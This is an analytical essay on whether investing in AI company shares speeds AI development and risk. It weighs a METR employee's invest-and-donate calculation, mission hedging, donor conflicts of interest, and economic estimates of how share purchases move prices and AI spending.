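In a rough calculation, DanielW supposed that AI has a one in eight chance of killing all 8 billion people, or one billion deaths on average. Total investment in AI was a little under $2 trillion, which works out to about one death for every $2,000. He suggested that a person with these beliefs should therefore regard contributing $2,000 to AI development as roughly as bad as killing a stranger.

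A commenter replied that this treats each invested dollar as an extra dollar for AI. The commenter argued that if one person invests, the companies will choose to raise less from everyone else, and will end up with slightly more money than otherwise, a slightly better interest rate, and less fundraising work. DanielW answered that investment generally works the opposite way. He said that if he invests a dollar, that encourages someone else to invest a dollar, which then serves as collateral for borrowing another two.

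This disagreement can change the result by a factor of 40. If a dollar displaces 90 cents of other people's money, it adds 10 cents. If it displaces nothing and attracts Steve's dollar and the two borrowed ones, it adds $4. DanielW's $2,000 would become $20,000 in the first case and $500 in the second. Both figures depend on the danger growing in proportion to spending, which is doubtful because extra money might make AI arrive a little sooner without making it much more likely to kill people.

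Displacement seems more likely for an ordinary purchase of shares. In the earlier example, the 26th investor could get shares only because the other 25 sold some. In an offering like Anthropic's IPO, one buyer can displace another completely. But the displaced buyer may still put the money into another AI company.

A purchase can attract Steve only if he has some reason to care about it. He might think the first investor knows something, or he might make a habit of buying whatever has recently gone up. A large purchase by a famous investor can persuade others to follow. An anonymous $10,000 order gives Steve almost no information, although in an enthusiastic market even small rises may encourage a few people to buy.

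The collateral argument depends on whether the company receives the money. Lenders may provide a company that rents out AI chips with $2 for every dollar its shareholders put in. If the company has already borrowed as much as lenders will allow, a new dollar from shareholders pays for $3 of chips. But the company doesn't receive that dollar when Steve buys existing shares from another investor.

DanielW accepted much of this. He said his calculation was about contributions to AI development, including money spent on AI products, and that personal investments have little direct effect on a company unless the investor buys in an IPO or through private equity. He thought selling shares mainly sends a signal, which works best when the seller is a fund that provides companies with new money. He also thought AI would be easier to regulate if it were less profitable and less popular. Another commenter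 agreed about the direction of the effect but thought one person's decision not to invest would make very little difference.

Signals can attract or discourage other investment even when the share price doesn't change. A commenter elsewhere on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the campaign against apartheid South Africa as an example of divestment that grew until it had a large economic effect, although the study MacAskill cited found no discernible effect on share prices. DanielW was especially concerned about well-known critics of AI, because other people notice what they do. An investor who tells nobody about their shares can affect other investors only through the price.

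## The view that the returns outweigh the harm

A person can accept that buying AI shares slightly speeds up AI and still think they should buy them. If the shares do well, the gains could pay for safety work that does more good than the purchase did harm. An employee of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do, made this case in reply to ashl's 2026 post. The employee thought people affect AI far more through their careers and donations than through their investments, so a donor who avoids technology shares gives up money that could achieve much more.

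### The METR calculation

The employee compared a $5 billion investment in Nvidia with a $50 million donation to METR. They measured how each would affect spending on AI infrastructure (the "build-out") and counted every extra dollar spent as harm.

They guessed that Nvidia would put $2 trillion into the build-out over the next couple of years, or $1 trillion if there were a pause in AI development. (Nvidia mostly sells chips to the companies that build data centres, so these figures make more sense for the whole industry.) A pause would therefore prevent $1 trillion of spending. They gave METR at least a 2.5% chance of contributing substantially to a pause, and supposed that it would deserve 10% of the credit. METR's expected effect is then:

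$1 trillion × 2.5% × 10% = $2.5 billion

If another $50 million would double this effect, each donated dollar prevents $50 of AI spending.

The employee then supposed that half of the $5 billion investment reaches the build-out, which adds $2.5 billion of spending. A donation of $50 million, or 1% of the investment, would cancel that out. So if Nvidia's total return beats the alternative's by more than one percentage point, an investor who donates the difference does more good than harm. According to the employee, Nvidia had beaten the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by about 500% over the previous five years.

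| Assumption | Figure | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending that a pause would prevent | $1 trillion | A guess |
| Chance that METR helps to cause a pause | 2.5% | A guess, apparently only for worlds where AI looks unacceptably dangerous |
| METR's share of the credit | 10% | A guess |
| Cost of doubling METR's effect | $50 million | Cautious, since the employee put METR's whole budget at a few million |
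| Part of the investment that reaches the build-out | 50% | Probably much too high for existing shares |
| Nvidia's extra return | 500% | Taken from the past five years |
| Part of the extra return that the investor donates | 100% | Leaves nothing for tax or the investor |

The arithmetic is correct, but the numbers can't all be right at this scale. An extra 500% on $5 billion is $25 billion. If each donated dollar prevented $50 of AI spending, donating that $25 billion would prevent $1.25 trillion, which is more than a pause would prevent. METR has about 35 employees and couldn't use $25 billion. Someone who invests $10,000 doesn't have this problem, because their donation would be too small to use up the good opportunities.

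For the small investor, the conclusion depends mostly on Nvidia's extra return. If it is 500%, each donated dollar needs to prevent only 10 cents of AI spending, so the argument would hold even if the employee's estimate of METR's value were 500 times too high. If the extra return is 5%, each donated dollar has to prevent $10 of spending. If it is zero, there is no extra money to donate, and the argument fails however valuable METR is.

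### ashl's replies

ashl objected that the result relied heavily on the guesses about METR's chance of contributing to a pause and its share of the credit. The employee admitted that they hadn't given evidence for these, but said METR was only an example. There are many places to donate, and the best of them needs to be only 1% as good as the calculation claimed. That is a good answer for someone who expects Nvidia to repeat its past performance, but not for someone who expects it to do slightly better than the index.

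ashl also pointed out that AI companies can spend money on politics too. If a company gets $20 of extra build-out for each dollar of lobbying, by making a pause less likely, then an investment could do far more harm than the calculation allowed. Suppose 50 cents of each invested dollar reaches the company and all of it goes on lobbying. The harm is then $10 per dollar invested instead of 50 cents, and Nvidia's extra return has to be 20% instead of 1%.

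The employee replied that companies take their best lobbying opportunities first, whether or not anyone buys a few more shares. It would be strange if adding $10 billion to the industry's $3 trillion let it build an extra $200 billion of data centres. The employee thought an extra dollar would probably add about a dollar of build-out. This seems right, since rich companies can already afford all the lobbyists they want. But safety donors also fund their best opportunities first, so the same reasoning lowers the value of an extra donation.

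The employee also doubted that the two sides' spending would be equally effective. METR mostly does research, and the employee thought lobbyists with the truth on their side have a large advantage if the evidence is easy to understand. A company would look ridiculous if it denied that recent models can complete much longer tasks than GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could. The advantage is smaller on questions such as whether a future system will be safe, which nobody can yet settle with a simple test.

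ashl accepted that investing and donating could make sense for people who are confident about where to donate, particularly if they expect powerful AI to take longer. ashl wasn't confident enough to accept a harm that seemed certain in exchange for a benefit that might never come.

### The break-even condition

The general form of the argument is that buying AI shares does more good than harm if:

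**extra return × value of a donated dollar > harm per dollar invested**

The extra return is how much more each invested dollar earns than it would have in the alternative investment. The value of a donated dollar is the AI spending it prevents, or another benefit the donor considers equally good. The harm is the AI spending that each invested dollar adds. In the METR calculation, the donation's benefit and the harm are equal when the extra return is 1%, because 1% × $50 is 50 cents.

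Suppose someone invests $10,000 in Nvidia and gains 80% over five years, while an index fund gains 60%. They make $8,000, but the index fund would have given them $6,000 to donate anyway, so choosing Nvidia adds only $2,000. If each invested dollar adds 5 cents of AI spending, the investment causes $500 of it. To offset that, each dollar of the extra $2,000 has to prevent 25 cents of AI spending if they donate it all. If they pay a fifth of the extra gain in tax and donate half of the rest, they give only $800 more, and each of those dollars has to prevent about 63 cents.

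The harm is also smaller for someone who switches to AI stocks from an index fund, since the fund already owns AI shares. In an earlier post, *Investing in light of AI risk*, ashl noted that AI developers and their suppliers make up nearly 30% of a popular S&P 500 fund.

An index fund may not be the best alternative to AI stocks. ashl looked for investments that would do well if AI keeps advancing but wouldn't speed it up, and suggested metals such as gallium and germanium. These are by-products of mining other metals, so their supply doesn't rise much when their price does. Buying and storing them might make AI hardware slightly more expensive. If such an investment paid as well as Nvidia, there would be no reason to buy Nvidia, but ashl didn't estimate the alternatives' returns.

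The condition won't persuade someone who thinks it is simply wrong to profit from a dangerous industry. The METR employee made an exception for people with this kind of moral rule.

### Why past returns aren't enough

People who bought Nvidia shares five years ago made a lot of money because the company did much better than investors then expected. Today's price already reflects investors' higher expectations. To earn an extra return, beyond any reward for taking more risk, a buyer now needs Nvidia to beat those expectations too.

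A company also has a harder time outperforming an index as it becomes a larger part of that index. If Nvidia started at 8% of an index and rose by 600% over five years while the index rose by 100%, it would end up as 28% of the index. This is possible, but few companies have ever come close to that share.

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, warned against relying on a single company in *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026). He cited research by Hendrik Bessembinder on about 26,000 US shares since 1926, which found that most of them returned less over their lifetimes than one-month government debt. About 4% of companies accounted for all of the market's net gain. These results show that a person who picks one share will probably be disappointed, but not that AI shares have a low expected return, because a few enormous winners can greatly raise the average.

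Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in 2024 that the market still underestimated AI's long-term effects. About half of his investments were in shares of AI companies, especially chip makers. Many worried investors are tempted to buy because they agree with him. To justify buying on these grounds, they have to expect not only that AI will advance quickly but also that it will make these companies more money than other investors think it will.

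### Mission hedging

AI shares might be a good investment for a safety donor even if they do no better than an index fund on average, because they may pay most when donations are most useful. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran called this strategy "mission hedging". In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), she gave the example of a charity that fights lung cancer and owns tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the tobacco companies make more money and so does the charity. Each dollar the charity spends may also do more good, because an advertisement that persuades a fixed percentage of smokers to quit helps more people when there are more smokers.

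In a similar example for AI, suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. A donor has $100,000 and plans to give it all away in five years. In the fast world there is less time to make AI safe, so each dollar of safety funding does three times as much good as in the slow world, where a dollar does one unit of good.

| | Fast AI | Slow AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from an index fund | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
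| Money from AI shares | $250,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Good done per dollar | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Good done with the index fund | 450,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| Good done with AI shares | 750,000 | 50,000 | 400,000 |

The two investments make the same amount on average, but the AI shares do a third more good. To include this in the break-even condition, the donor must multiply the extra return in each world by the value of a donated dollar there before averaging. The AI shares return 100 percentage points more than the fund in the fast world and 100 points less in the slow one. The average is (1 × 3 − 1 × 1) ÷ 2 = 1, so the donor can accept up to one unit of harm per dollar invested.

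The result reverses if money is more useful in the slow world. If a dollar does one unit of good in the fast world and three in the slow one, the AI shares produce 200,000 units of good and the index fund still produces 300,000.

Roth Tran's full model included the direct harm from investing and the donations a charity might lose if its supporters disliked its investments. She concluded that the direct harm matters only for very large investments, usually much larger than mission hedging would require. She also told the American Economic Association that mission hedging was "a specific strategy for specific foundations", and that divestment could still suit an institution with broader aims, such as a university.

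### Whether AI shares are a good hedge

Michael Dickens, who has written several essays on how altruists should invest, tested the idea in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022). Under most of the assumptions he tried, a donor did better by putting their next dollar into a well-diversified portfolio than into a hedge.

One reason was that the available shares followed AI progress poorly. Dickens thought that a simple portfolio of AI shares would have a correlation with AI progress of 0.3 at best, where 1 means that two things move together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Between 2008 and 2021, an index of chip companies had a correlation of 0.17 with improvements in AI test scores. The S&P 500's was 0.15, so a donor who wanted a hedge could have bought an ordinary index fund. AI now matters far more to these companies' profits, so the correlation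 may well be higher today, but there are only a few years of data to check this.

Dickens was also unsure how the value of a donation depends on the speed of AI. He compared safety research to drawing ideas from an urn. If powerful AI is many years away, someone else will probably draw the crucial idea eventually, so an extra researcher matters less, which favours hedging. But faster progress leaves less time for investments to grow. When he used a model in which a donor's wealth grows until powerful AI arrives, he couldn't find any reasonable numbers that favoured hedging.

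He assumed that AI shares would return 7% a year, less than the 9% he expected from his preferred portfolio. His essay is therefore a reason to doubt hedging, but it doesn't apply to someone who buys AI shares expecting them to beat the market.

### Conflicts of interest and credibility

Todd's 2024 article discussed how a crash in AI shares would affect people working on AI safety. One commenter replied that safety donors shouldn't own the shares at all, because they would avoid funding anything that might seriously damage the companies, keep putting off selling, and support a pause only after they had sold.

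Someone suggested holding the shares in a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity, so that the donor has less to gain personally. The commenter answered that a donor who dreams of giving away a billion dollars would still want AI companies to succeed. Asked how this bias compared with the benefit of the extra donations, they said that everyone could die if the bias stopped enough people from acting, but they didn't say how large the bias was.

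Whether the returns outweigh the harm probably depends on how much influence the investor has. Suppose a person who decides on $10 million of safety grants a year also owns $200,000 of AI shares, which earn an extra 20% over five years, giving them another $40,000 to donate. If owning the shares biases their decisions enough to make the grants even 1% less effective, they waste the equivalent of $100,000 every year. A programmer who gives to a fund that other people manage would do much less harm by being biased.

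Another participant thought most people would find it hypocritical to warn the public about reckless companies while profiting from them. Todd also worried about bias and credibility, but thought avoiding AI shares would be extremely expensive. If AI transforms the economy, he argued, AI companies could grow from 5% of the stock market to more than 50%. Their shares would then do about ten times as well as an index fund, and a donor who owned only the fund would miss out on 90% of the money.

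This depends on the companies' current share of the index. By ashl's broader definition, they are nearly 30% of the S&P 500. Since they can't become more than 100% of it, they can't do much more than three times as well as the index from here. A donor who chose the index fund would give up at most about 70% of the money, and would probably find their investments much easier to defend in public.

### Donors who own the same shares

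Todd noted that many of the largest AI safety donors already depend on AI companies. As far as he could tell, Good Ventures, a foundation that funds much of the field, still owned shares in Meta, and other donors had stakes in Anthropic. A crash could halve these donors' wealth at once. Lewars made the same point after chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value in July 2026. In April, Anthropic's employees had been so reluctant to sell their shares that investors couldn't buy as many as they wanted.

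Lewars thought a donated dollar would be worth most just after a crash, when charities were losing their funding, while a mission hedger expects it to be worth most when AI companies are thriving. Who is right depends partly on why the shares fall. If they fall because AI has slowed down, there is more time to make it safe and charities may need the money less urgently, as Todd pointed out. But shares can also fall while the technology keeps improving, because interest rates rise or profits disappoint. In 2022, for example, Nvidia lost more than half its value, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year.

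The other donors' investments matter even if there is no crash. In the two-world example, a dollar did three times as much good in the fast world because AI safety was more urgent. But if the largest donors own AI shares, they will have much more money in that world and will already have funded the best projects. If this reduced the value of an extra dollar from three units to one, the advantage of owning AI shares would disappear. Lewars expected AI safety to be extremely well funded in 2027. A small donor might therefore do more good by owning something else and giving when the large donors can't.

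### Gains that arrive too late

The commenter who wanted donors to sell their AI shares agreed that the shares would probably do well, but feared that the largest gains would come only months before AI systems began to improve themselves and killed everyone. That would leave no time to use the money.

Someone replied that AI will automate many tasks before it becomes that dangerous, and that share prices will rise as investors see this coming. Todd added that, unless catastrophe is very likely, much of the good donors can do may come after AI has transformed the economy. The commenter thought it highly speculative that people would survive that transformation. A donor who shares this view would care only about money they can spend before it happens.

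Selling some shares every year would reduce the risk of donating too late, although the donor would miss part of any later rise in their price. Charities also need time to hire and train people, so they can't do much with a donation that arrives in the last few months.

A donor could give the money away today instead of investing it in AI shares or an index fund. If safety donations become 20% less useful each year as time runs out, AI shares have to rise by 25% a year after tax to do as much good as donating now, before counting any harm from the purchase.

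## How far a purchase moves the share price

The METR employee guessed that half of each dollar invested in Nvidia reaches the build-out. Replacing that guess with an estimate requires the price multiplier, which is how many dollars of market value each dollar of net purchases adds. Economists' estimates of the multiplier differ by a factor of about 20. Some economists calculate how much extra return investors would want for holding a slightly riskier portfolio, and get a multiplier close to zero. Others measure how far a company's share price rose when funds bought its shares for reasons unrelated to its prospects, and get a multiplier close to one.

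### The risk-sharing formula

The economists Berk and van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, a 2025 article in the Journal of Financial Economics, calculated how much divestment raises a company's cost of capital. Like Christiano, they assume that the remaining investors want a higher return for taking on more of the company's risk. The result is approximately:

**change in cost of capital ≈ (socially conscious investors' wealth ÷ other investors' wealth) × market risk premium × targeted companies' share of the market × (1 − correlation²)**

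The market risk premium is the extra yearly return investors expect from shares over safe government debt. The correlation is between the returns of the targeted ("dirty") companies and those of the other ("clean") companies.

Berk and van Binsbergen set the premium at 6%. They counted a company as clean if it belonged to the FTSE4Good US index, which selects companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) grounds, and as dirty if it belonged only to a broader index of US companies. The dirty companies made up 27% of the total value and had a correlation of 0.93 with the clean ones. ESG funds held about 2% of the money in mutual funds.

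To see how the formula works, suppose the whole market is worth $100 and socially conscious investors own $2 of it. They would normally hold 54 cents of dirty shares. If they refuse, the other investors must hold another 54 cents' worth, about 0.55% of their $98. If dirty shares rose and fell independently of clean ones, these investors would want an extra return equal to 0.55% of the 6% premium, or 3.3 basis points a year (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). But they hold fewer clean shares than before, and because dirty and clean shares have a correlation of 0.93, this offsets about 86.5% of the extra risk. They want extra return only for the remaining 13.5%, or about 0.45 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen report 0.44, presumably because they rounded the inputs differently. Investors who previously required 8% a year from a dirty company now require 8.0044%.

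The table shows how the answer changes with the inputs. The last row applies the formula to AI, using ashl's figure of nearly 30% for AI companies' share of the S&P 500. The other two AI inputs are assumptions: worried investors own 1% of the market and refuse to hold any AI shares, and AI shares have a correlation of 0.8 with other shares.

| Case | Wealth of those who refuse | Targeted share of market | Correlation | Change in cost of capital |
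|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 basis points |
| Industry groups' estimate of ESG wealth | 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 10.6 basis points |
| Dirty companies are those no ESG fund holds | 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.79 basis points |
| AI companies | 1% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.65 basis points |

The AI figure is probably too low. In the fuller version of the formula, Berk and van Binsbergen also multiply by the variance of the dirty shares' returns divided by the variance of the market's. They could leave out this ratio because dirty shares were about as volatile as the market, but AI shares tend to be more volatile. If their volatility is 1.5 times the market's, their variance is 2.25 times as large, and the change in the cost of capital is about 1.5 basis points.

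Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2024), in *Sustainable Investing*, checked the main estimate with a different model and got 0.49 basis points. They warned against concluding that divestment never works, because the effect depends heavily on how many people take part. If half of all wealth refused to hold the dirty companies, their model's estimate would rise to 24 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen agree that participation matters, but they think socially conscious investors would need to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

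### From the cost of capital to the price

A change in a company's cost of capital, in percentage points, is much smaller than the percentage change in share price that goes with it. A share's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when the return investors require rises by one percentage point. If investors require 5% from a company that will earn the same amount forever, its duration is about 20. Companies with growing profits usually have longer durations because more of their value depends on the distant future.

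With a duration of 25, a rise of 0.44 basis points in the cost of capital lowers the price by about 0.11%. In that example, socially conscious investors gave up 2% of the dirty companies' shares. The price multiplier is therefore 0.11 ÷ 2, or about 0.055. The same calculation for AI companies gives a multiplier of 0.16, or 0.37 if their shares are 1.5 times as volatile as the market. A purchase raises the price by as much as an equal sale lowers it.

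The multiplier is also smaller when the targeted companies make up less of the market, because investors can easily take on a little more of a risk when it is a small part of their wealth. If AI companies made up 3% of the market instead of 30%, and nothing else changed, the multiplier would be a tenth as large.

All these figures assume that other investors notice small differences in return and adjust their holdings. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton that the correlation in the data is so high that some investors will hold more dirty stocks "for almost no inducement". That reasonably describes what a well-informed investor should do, but many investors follow an index, have promised to keep a fixed part of their money in certain assets, or don't look at their portfolios very often. If most of them ignore a small change in price, it takes a larger one to get the few who respond to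 trade enough.

### Joining and leaving ethical indexes

Berk and van Binsbergen also estimated the effect from changes in the FTSE4Good index between 2002 and 2021, since funds that track the index have to buy a company when it joins and sell it when it leaves. They found that joining raised a company's share price by an estimated 0.24%, and they couldn't rule out an effect of zero. At a duration of 25, a 0.24% rise in the share price lowers the cost of capital by about one basis point.

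The result supports their claim that ESG funds have had little influence on companies. It is much weaker evidence that the price multiplier is close to zero, because the funds bought so little. The largest fund, run by Vanguard, had $12 billion in 2021, when the US stock market was worth about $50 trillion, so it could have owned about 0.024% of a typical company. All ESG index funds together had a little over $200 billion. If they had all copied this index, they would have owned about 0.4% of each company. At a multiplier of one, purchases of this size would raise the price by 0.024% to 0.4%, a range that includes the measured rise of 0.24%.

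Gehricke, Aschakulporn and colleagues found larger effects in *The effect of Divestment from ESG Exchange Traded Funds*. They identified 45,397 occasions between 2013 and 2022 when one of 176 ESG funds stopped holding a company. Those companies' shares then did worse, particularly when several funds sold in the same quarter, and hadn't recovered five quarters later. When many funds sold together, the companies' cost of capital also rose, though more slowly. However, a fund may sell a company because of a scandal or a worse ESG rating, which could lower the price even if no fund sold. The study is therefore stronger evidence that divested companies do badly than that divestment is the reason.

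### Money entering the whole stock market

Gabaix and Koijen (2023), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, estimated that when someone sells $1 of bonds to buy $1 of shares, the value of the whole stock market rises by about $5. Before releasing the paper, they asked people on Twitter and at an online finance seminar what would happen if a fund slowly bought $1 billion of US shares with money from bonds. The median answer in both groups was that the market's value wouldn't change.

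Their explanation is that many investors keep a roughly fixed proportion of their money in shares. Suppose one fund owns every share in the market and promises customers that it will keep 80% of its money in shares. It has $8,000 of shares and $2,000 of bonds. A customer then moves $1,000 into it from a separate bond fund. The fund wants to buy another $800 of shares, but nobody has any to sell, so the price rises. This makes the fund richer, so it wants still more shares, and the price rises again.

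The price stops rising when the fund's shares are worth $12,000. The fund then has $3,000 in bonds, so 80% of its money is in shares, as it promised. The fund's attempt to buy $800 of shares has raised the market's value by $4,000, five times as much, although the companies' expected profits haven't changed.

In real markets, some investors sell shares when prices seem high, but Gabaix and Koijen found few with enough money to affect prices much. Hedge funds owned less than 5% of the US stock market, and they sold shares during the 2007–2009 financial crisis instead of buying them cheaply.

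Measuring the multiplier is difficult because good economic news makes people buy shares and also raises prices directly. Gabaix and Koijen looked for purchases unrelated to such news. They used quarterly data from 1993 to 2018 on the holdings of large groups of investors, such as pension funds, mutual funds and foreign investors. They estimated how much of each group's buying followed economic growth and other influences that all the groups shared, and subtracted that part.

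The remaining purchases were specific to each group. Some groups are so large that smaller groups' purchases don't cancel out their unusual ones, so Gabaix and Koijen could compare these unusual purchases with the market's return in the same quarter. They estimated a multiplier between 4.7 and 5.9, depending on which shared influences they removed, with standard errors of 1.0 to 1.2. They found no sign that prices fell back over the following year, but the estimates became too uncertain to show whether the effect lasted much longer.

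The main weakness of the estimate is that it might not account for a shared influence on buyers. If several large groups bought shares because of the same good news, and the method treated their purchases as unrelated, the estimated effect of buying would include some of the effect of the news. Adding more controls barely changed the estimate, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out.

### Why the multiplier of five doesn't apply to a switch

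A person who sells an index fund to buy Nvidia adds no money to the stock market. A fund that has promised to keep 80% of its money in shares can't sell to a buyer who wants more shares in total, but it can easily sell some Nvidia shares, buy Microsoft with the money, and still have 80% in shares. Because shares in different companies are closer substitutes than shares and bonds, a switch between companies should move prices less than a purchase with money from outside the market.

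The two effects also require different evidence. According to *Causal Inference for Asset Pricing* (Haddad, He and colleagues, 2025), a standard comparison between stocks can show how readily investors swap one stock for a similar one, but not how the whole market responds when money comes in, because that response affects every stock in the comparison.

The larger multiplier does matter for someone who would otherwise have kept their money in bonds. Suppose they buy $1 million of Nvidia shares, which is equivalent to buying $1 million of the whole market and then exchanging it for Nvidia. Buying the market raises its value by about $5 million. If the rise is spread evenly, AI companies, which make up nearly 30% of the market, gain about $1.5 million of that. The exchange then raises Nvidia's price relative to the others. An investor who moves $1 million from bonds into an ordinary index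 fund also adds about $1.5 million to the value of AI companies.

### Estimates for single companies

Gabaix and Koijen collected several estimates of the multiplier for single companies. Researchers usually look for funds that must buy a share for a reason unrelated to the company's prospects, such as a change in the index they track. Chang, Hong and Liskovich got a multiplier of 0.7 to 2.5 from index changes, and Pavlova and Sikorskaya got 0.3 to 0.5.

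Other researchers studied the purchases funds make when they receive money. When customers add money to a mutual fund, the fund tends to buy more of the shares it already holds, so it may buy Intel because its customers received their yearly bonuses. Lou studied these purchases and estimated a multiplier of 1.2. Schmickler studied dividends, which funds often reinvest in their existing holdings, and estimated 0.8. These studies suggest that buying 1% of a company's shares raises the price by about 1%. Gabaix and Koijen also cite evidence that the multiplier is higher for larger companies, which would include most of the important AI companies.

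Single trades appear to have a much larger effect. In an example from Gabaix and Koijen, a trade equal to 2.5% of a day's volume permanently raises the price by 0.15%. If every share changes hands once in a year of 250 trading days, this trade involves 0.01% of the company, which implies a multiplier of 15. But the trade may be part of a larger order. If a fund splits a purchase into 15 equal trades and a researcher compares the total price rise with the size of only one of them, a multiplier of 1 will look like 15.

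Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, also started from how individual orders move prices, but he used a theory of the orders investors would place if the price changed. He concluded that each dollar spent on a company's shares adds on the order of one dollar to its market value. This is useful support for the fund studies because he used a different method.

### Whole categories of shares

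A study that measures only how far Nvidia's price rises compared with similar companies misses any part of the effect that spreads to AMD and other AI companies.

Gabaix and Koijen report that studies of whole categories of shares, such as those of small companies or companies with low prices relative to their assets, found multipliers of 4.8 to 5.7. One of these studies, by Ben-David and co-authors, examined a change in how Morningstar rates mutual funds, which led savers to move between types of fund. Investors can replace Nvidia with AMD more easily than they can replace every AI company with a bank or a supermarket, so the multiplier for AI companies as a group may be well above one.

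Nobody seems to have measured how far a purchase moves the share price of AI companies specifically. These companies are so large that many investors would notice if they became expensive relative to everything else, so they might not stay mispriced for as long as obscure small companies would.

### How long the effect lasts

In Lou's study, prices took six to nine quarters to return to their earlier level. Ben-David and co-authors found that the effect on whole categories took two to three years to disappear. If a purchase's multiplier starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero over two years, it averages 0.24 over a five-year holding period. For categories, a multiplier that starts at 5 and falls steadily to zero over two and a half years averages 1.25 over the same five years.

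These averages may understate how long an investor's influence on the price lasts. People who put money into a fund often withdraw it later, so some of the fall in price could come from funds selling the shares they bought. An investor who keeps their shares for five years doesn't cause that reversal. Pavlova and Sikorskaya found that companies that joined or left an index had different average returns over the next one to five years, so sustained demand may have a lasting effect on the cost of capital.

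A temporary rise in the share price can still help a company that sells shares while the price is high. If the company plans to raise money three years from now, a purchase today matters only to the extent that its effect on the price lasts until then.

### The disappearing index effect

The best-known evidence that purchases move share prices comes from companies joining the S&P 500, and it has become much weaker. In the 1990s, these companies' shares rose by an average of 7.4% more than expected. Greenwood and Sammon (2025), in *The Disappearing Index Effect*, found that the rise had fallen to less than 1% over the most recent decade, even though index funds had grown greatly. They found a similar decline in other index families. Their data cover 732 additions and 726 deletions between 1980 and 2020, according to CXO Advisory's *Revisiting Effects of S&P 500 Additions and Deletions*.

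If index funds have to buy 10% of a company and the price rises by 1%, the multiplier appears to be 0.1. In the 1990s the average rise was 7.4%, which would imply a multiplier of 0.74 for the same purchase. Markets may have become much better at absorbing purchases since then.

However, the funds' net purchase is often smaller than it looks, because many companies join the S&P 500 from the S&P 400, an index of medium-sized companies. Funds that track the S&P 400 sell these companies' shares on the same day as funds that track the S&P 500 buy them. Vijh and Wang (2022) found that shares of companies moving up fell by an average of 2.48% around the announcement, while shares of companies moving down rose by 1.37%. They attribute this to the growing amount of institutional money in medium-sized companies. Funds can therefore sell more of a promoted company's shares than they buy, in which case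 a positive multiplier implies that the price should fall.

Traders can also prepare for index additions. The index provider announces them an average of 4.8 days before they take effect, according to Alpha Architect, an investment firm, and traders may guess even earlier which companies are likely to join. They can buy the shares beforehand and sell them to the index funds on the day the addition takes effect, so part of the rise happens before a researcher starts measuring. Nobody prepares this way for a private investor's purchase of Nvidia. The shrinking index effect is a good reason to doubt multipliers well above one, but it doesn't show that the multiplier for an unannounced purchase is close to zero.

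### The dispute over measurement

Van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026) argue in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* that the usual methods can give badly wrong answers. The studies they criticise put the price multiplier at about 2, according to Chaudhry (2026), who discussed their paper.

An investor's response to a higher price depends on what they expect the price to do next. Suppose buying pushes a share 5% above its usual price. If an investor expects the price to fall back within a month, they have a strong reason to sell. If they expect it to take ten years, they lose only about half a percentage point a year by keeping the share, and may not bother selling. A researcher who ignores this difference could wrongly conclude that investors in the second case hardly care about returns.

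This matters a great deal for predicting how investors will behave in a different situation, but less for knowing how far prices rose after similar purchases. Either way, studies of lasting purchases are more relevant than studies of brief ones to an investor who plans to own AI shares for years.

Correcting the estimates could make them larger. The working paper *Demand Elasticity in Dynamic Asset Pricing* describes a model in which a purchase changes both a share's risk and its expected return, because investors will trade the share again later. In that model, the usual method's estimate of the demand curve's slope is only about 40% of the true value, so prices are more sensitive to purchases than the standard estimates suggest.

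Fuchs, Fukuda and Neuhann (2026) object more generally that estimates of how investors respond to prices always depend on assumptions about what investors want and how they expect shares to perform. They argue that even random purchases wouldn't reveal a number that applies everywhere. If they are right, nobody can simply apply a multiplier from index funds in 2005 to AI companies in 2026, and any figure for AI should have a wide range.

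### The effect of a $1 million purchase

Suppose someone sells $1 million of other shares to buy one five-millionth of a company worth $5 trillion. At a price multiplier of 1, the share price rises by 0.00002%, or an average of four thousandths of a cent on a $200 share. The company's market value rises by $1 million. If its shares have a duration of 25, its cost of capital falls by 0.00008 basis points.

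Nobody could detect this in market data. When the company's shares rise or fall by 1% in a day, its market value changes by $50 billion, which is 50,000 times as much. All the evidence therefore comes from much larger purchases, and applying it to a private investor requires assuming that small purchases have about the same effect per dollar on average.

When an investor switches from other shares into a large AI company, a price multiplier between 0.1 and 2 seems reasonable, averaged over the years they hold the shares. The risk-sharing formula gives 0.16 to 0.37 with AI inputs, and Lou's estimate gives 0.24 if the effect fades over two years. The lower end of the range is below these figures because traders in the largest companies may absorb purchases unusually well. A multiplier of 0.01 would require investors to be far more responsive than they were in any of the fund studies. The upper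 end, 2, is Chaudhry's summary of the single-company estimates, and it allows for some of the effect on other AI companies. A multiplier of 5 across the whole AI sector is possible at first, but it would have to last for years to give an average above 2.

A multiplier of 1 is a sensible working figure, which means the $1 million purchase adds $1 million to the company's market value. The plausible range is $100,000 to $2 million. If the effect fades, the multiplier is more likely to be below 1 than above it.

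## Whether a higher share price leads to more spending on AI

If a $1 million share purchase adds about $1 million to a company's market value, the company still has the same data centres and bank balance. Pass-through, the extra yearly AI spending for each dollar of added market value, depends on how its managers respond to the higher share price. They might sell new shares, borrow on better terms, or use shares to buy other companies or pay staff. The higher price might also encourage them to spend cash the company already has.

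### Selling new shares

A company that sells new shares equal to 6% of its existing ones raises an extra 6 cents for each dollar that buyers have added to its market value, as long as it doesn't respond to the higher price by selling fewer shares. Meta plans to raise $97.5 billion, which is about 6% of its value at the $625 offer price. Anthropic also received about 6% of its value in its IPO. Alphabet's plan to raise $84.75 billion is closer to 2% of its value.

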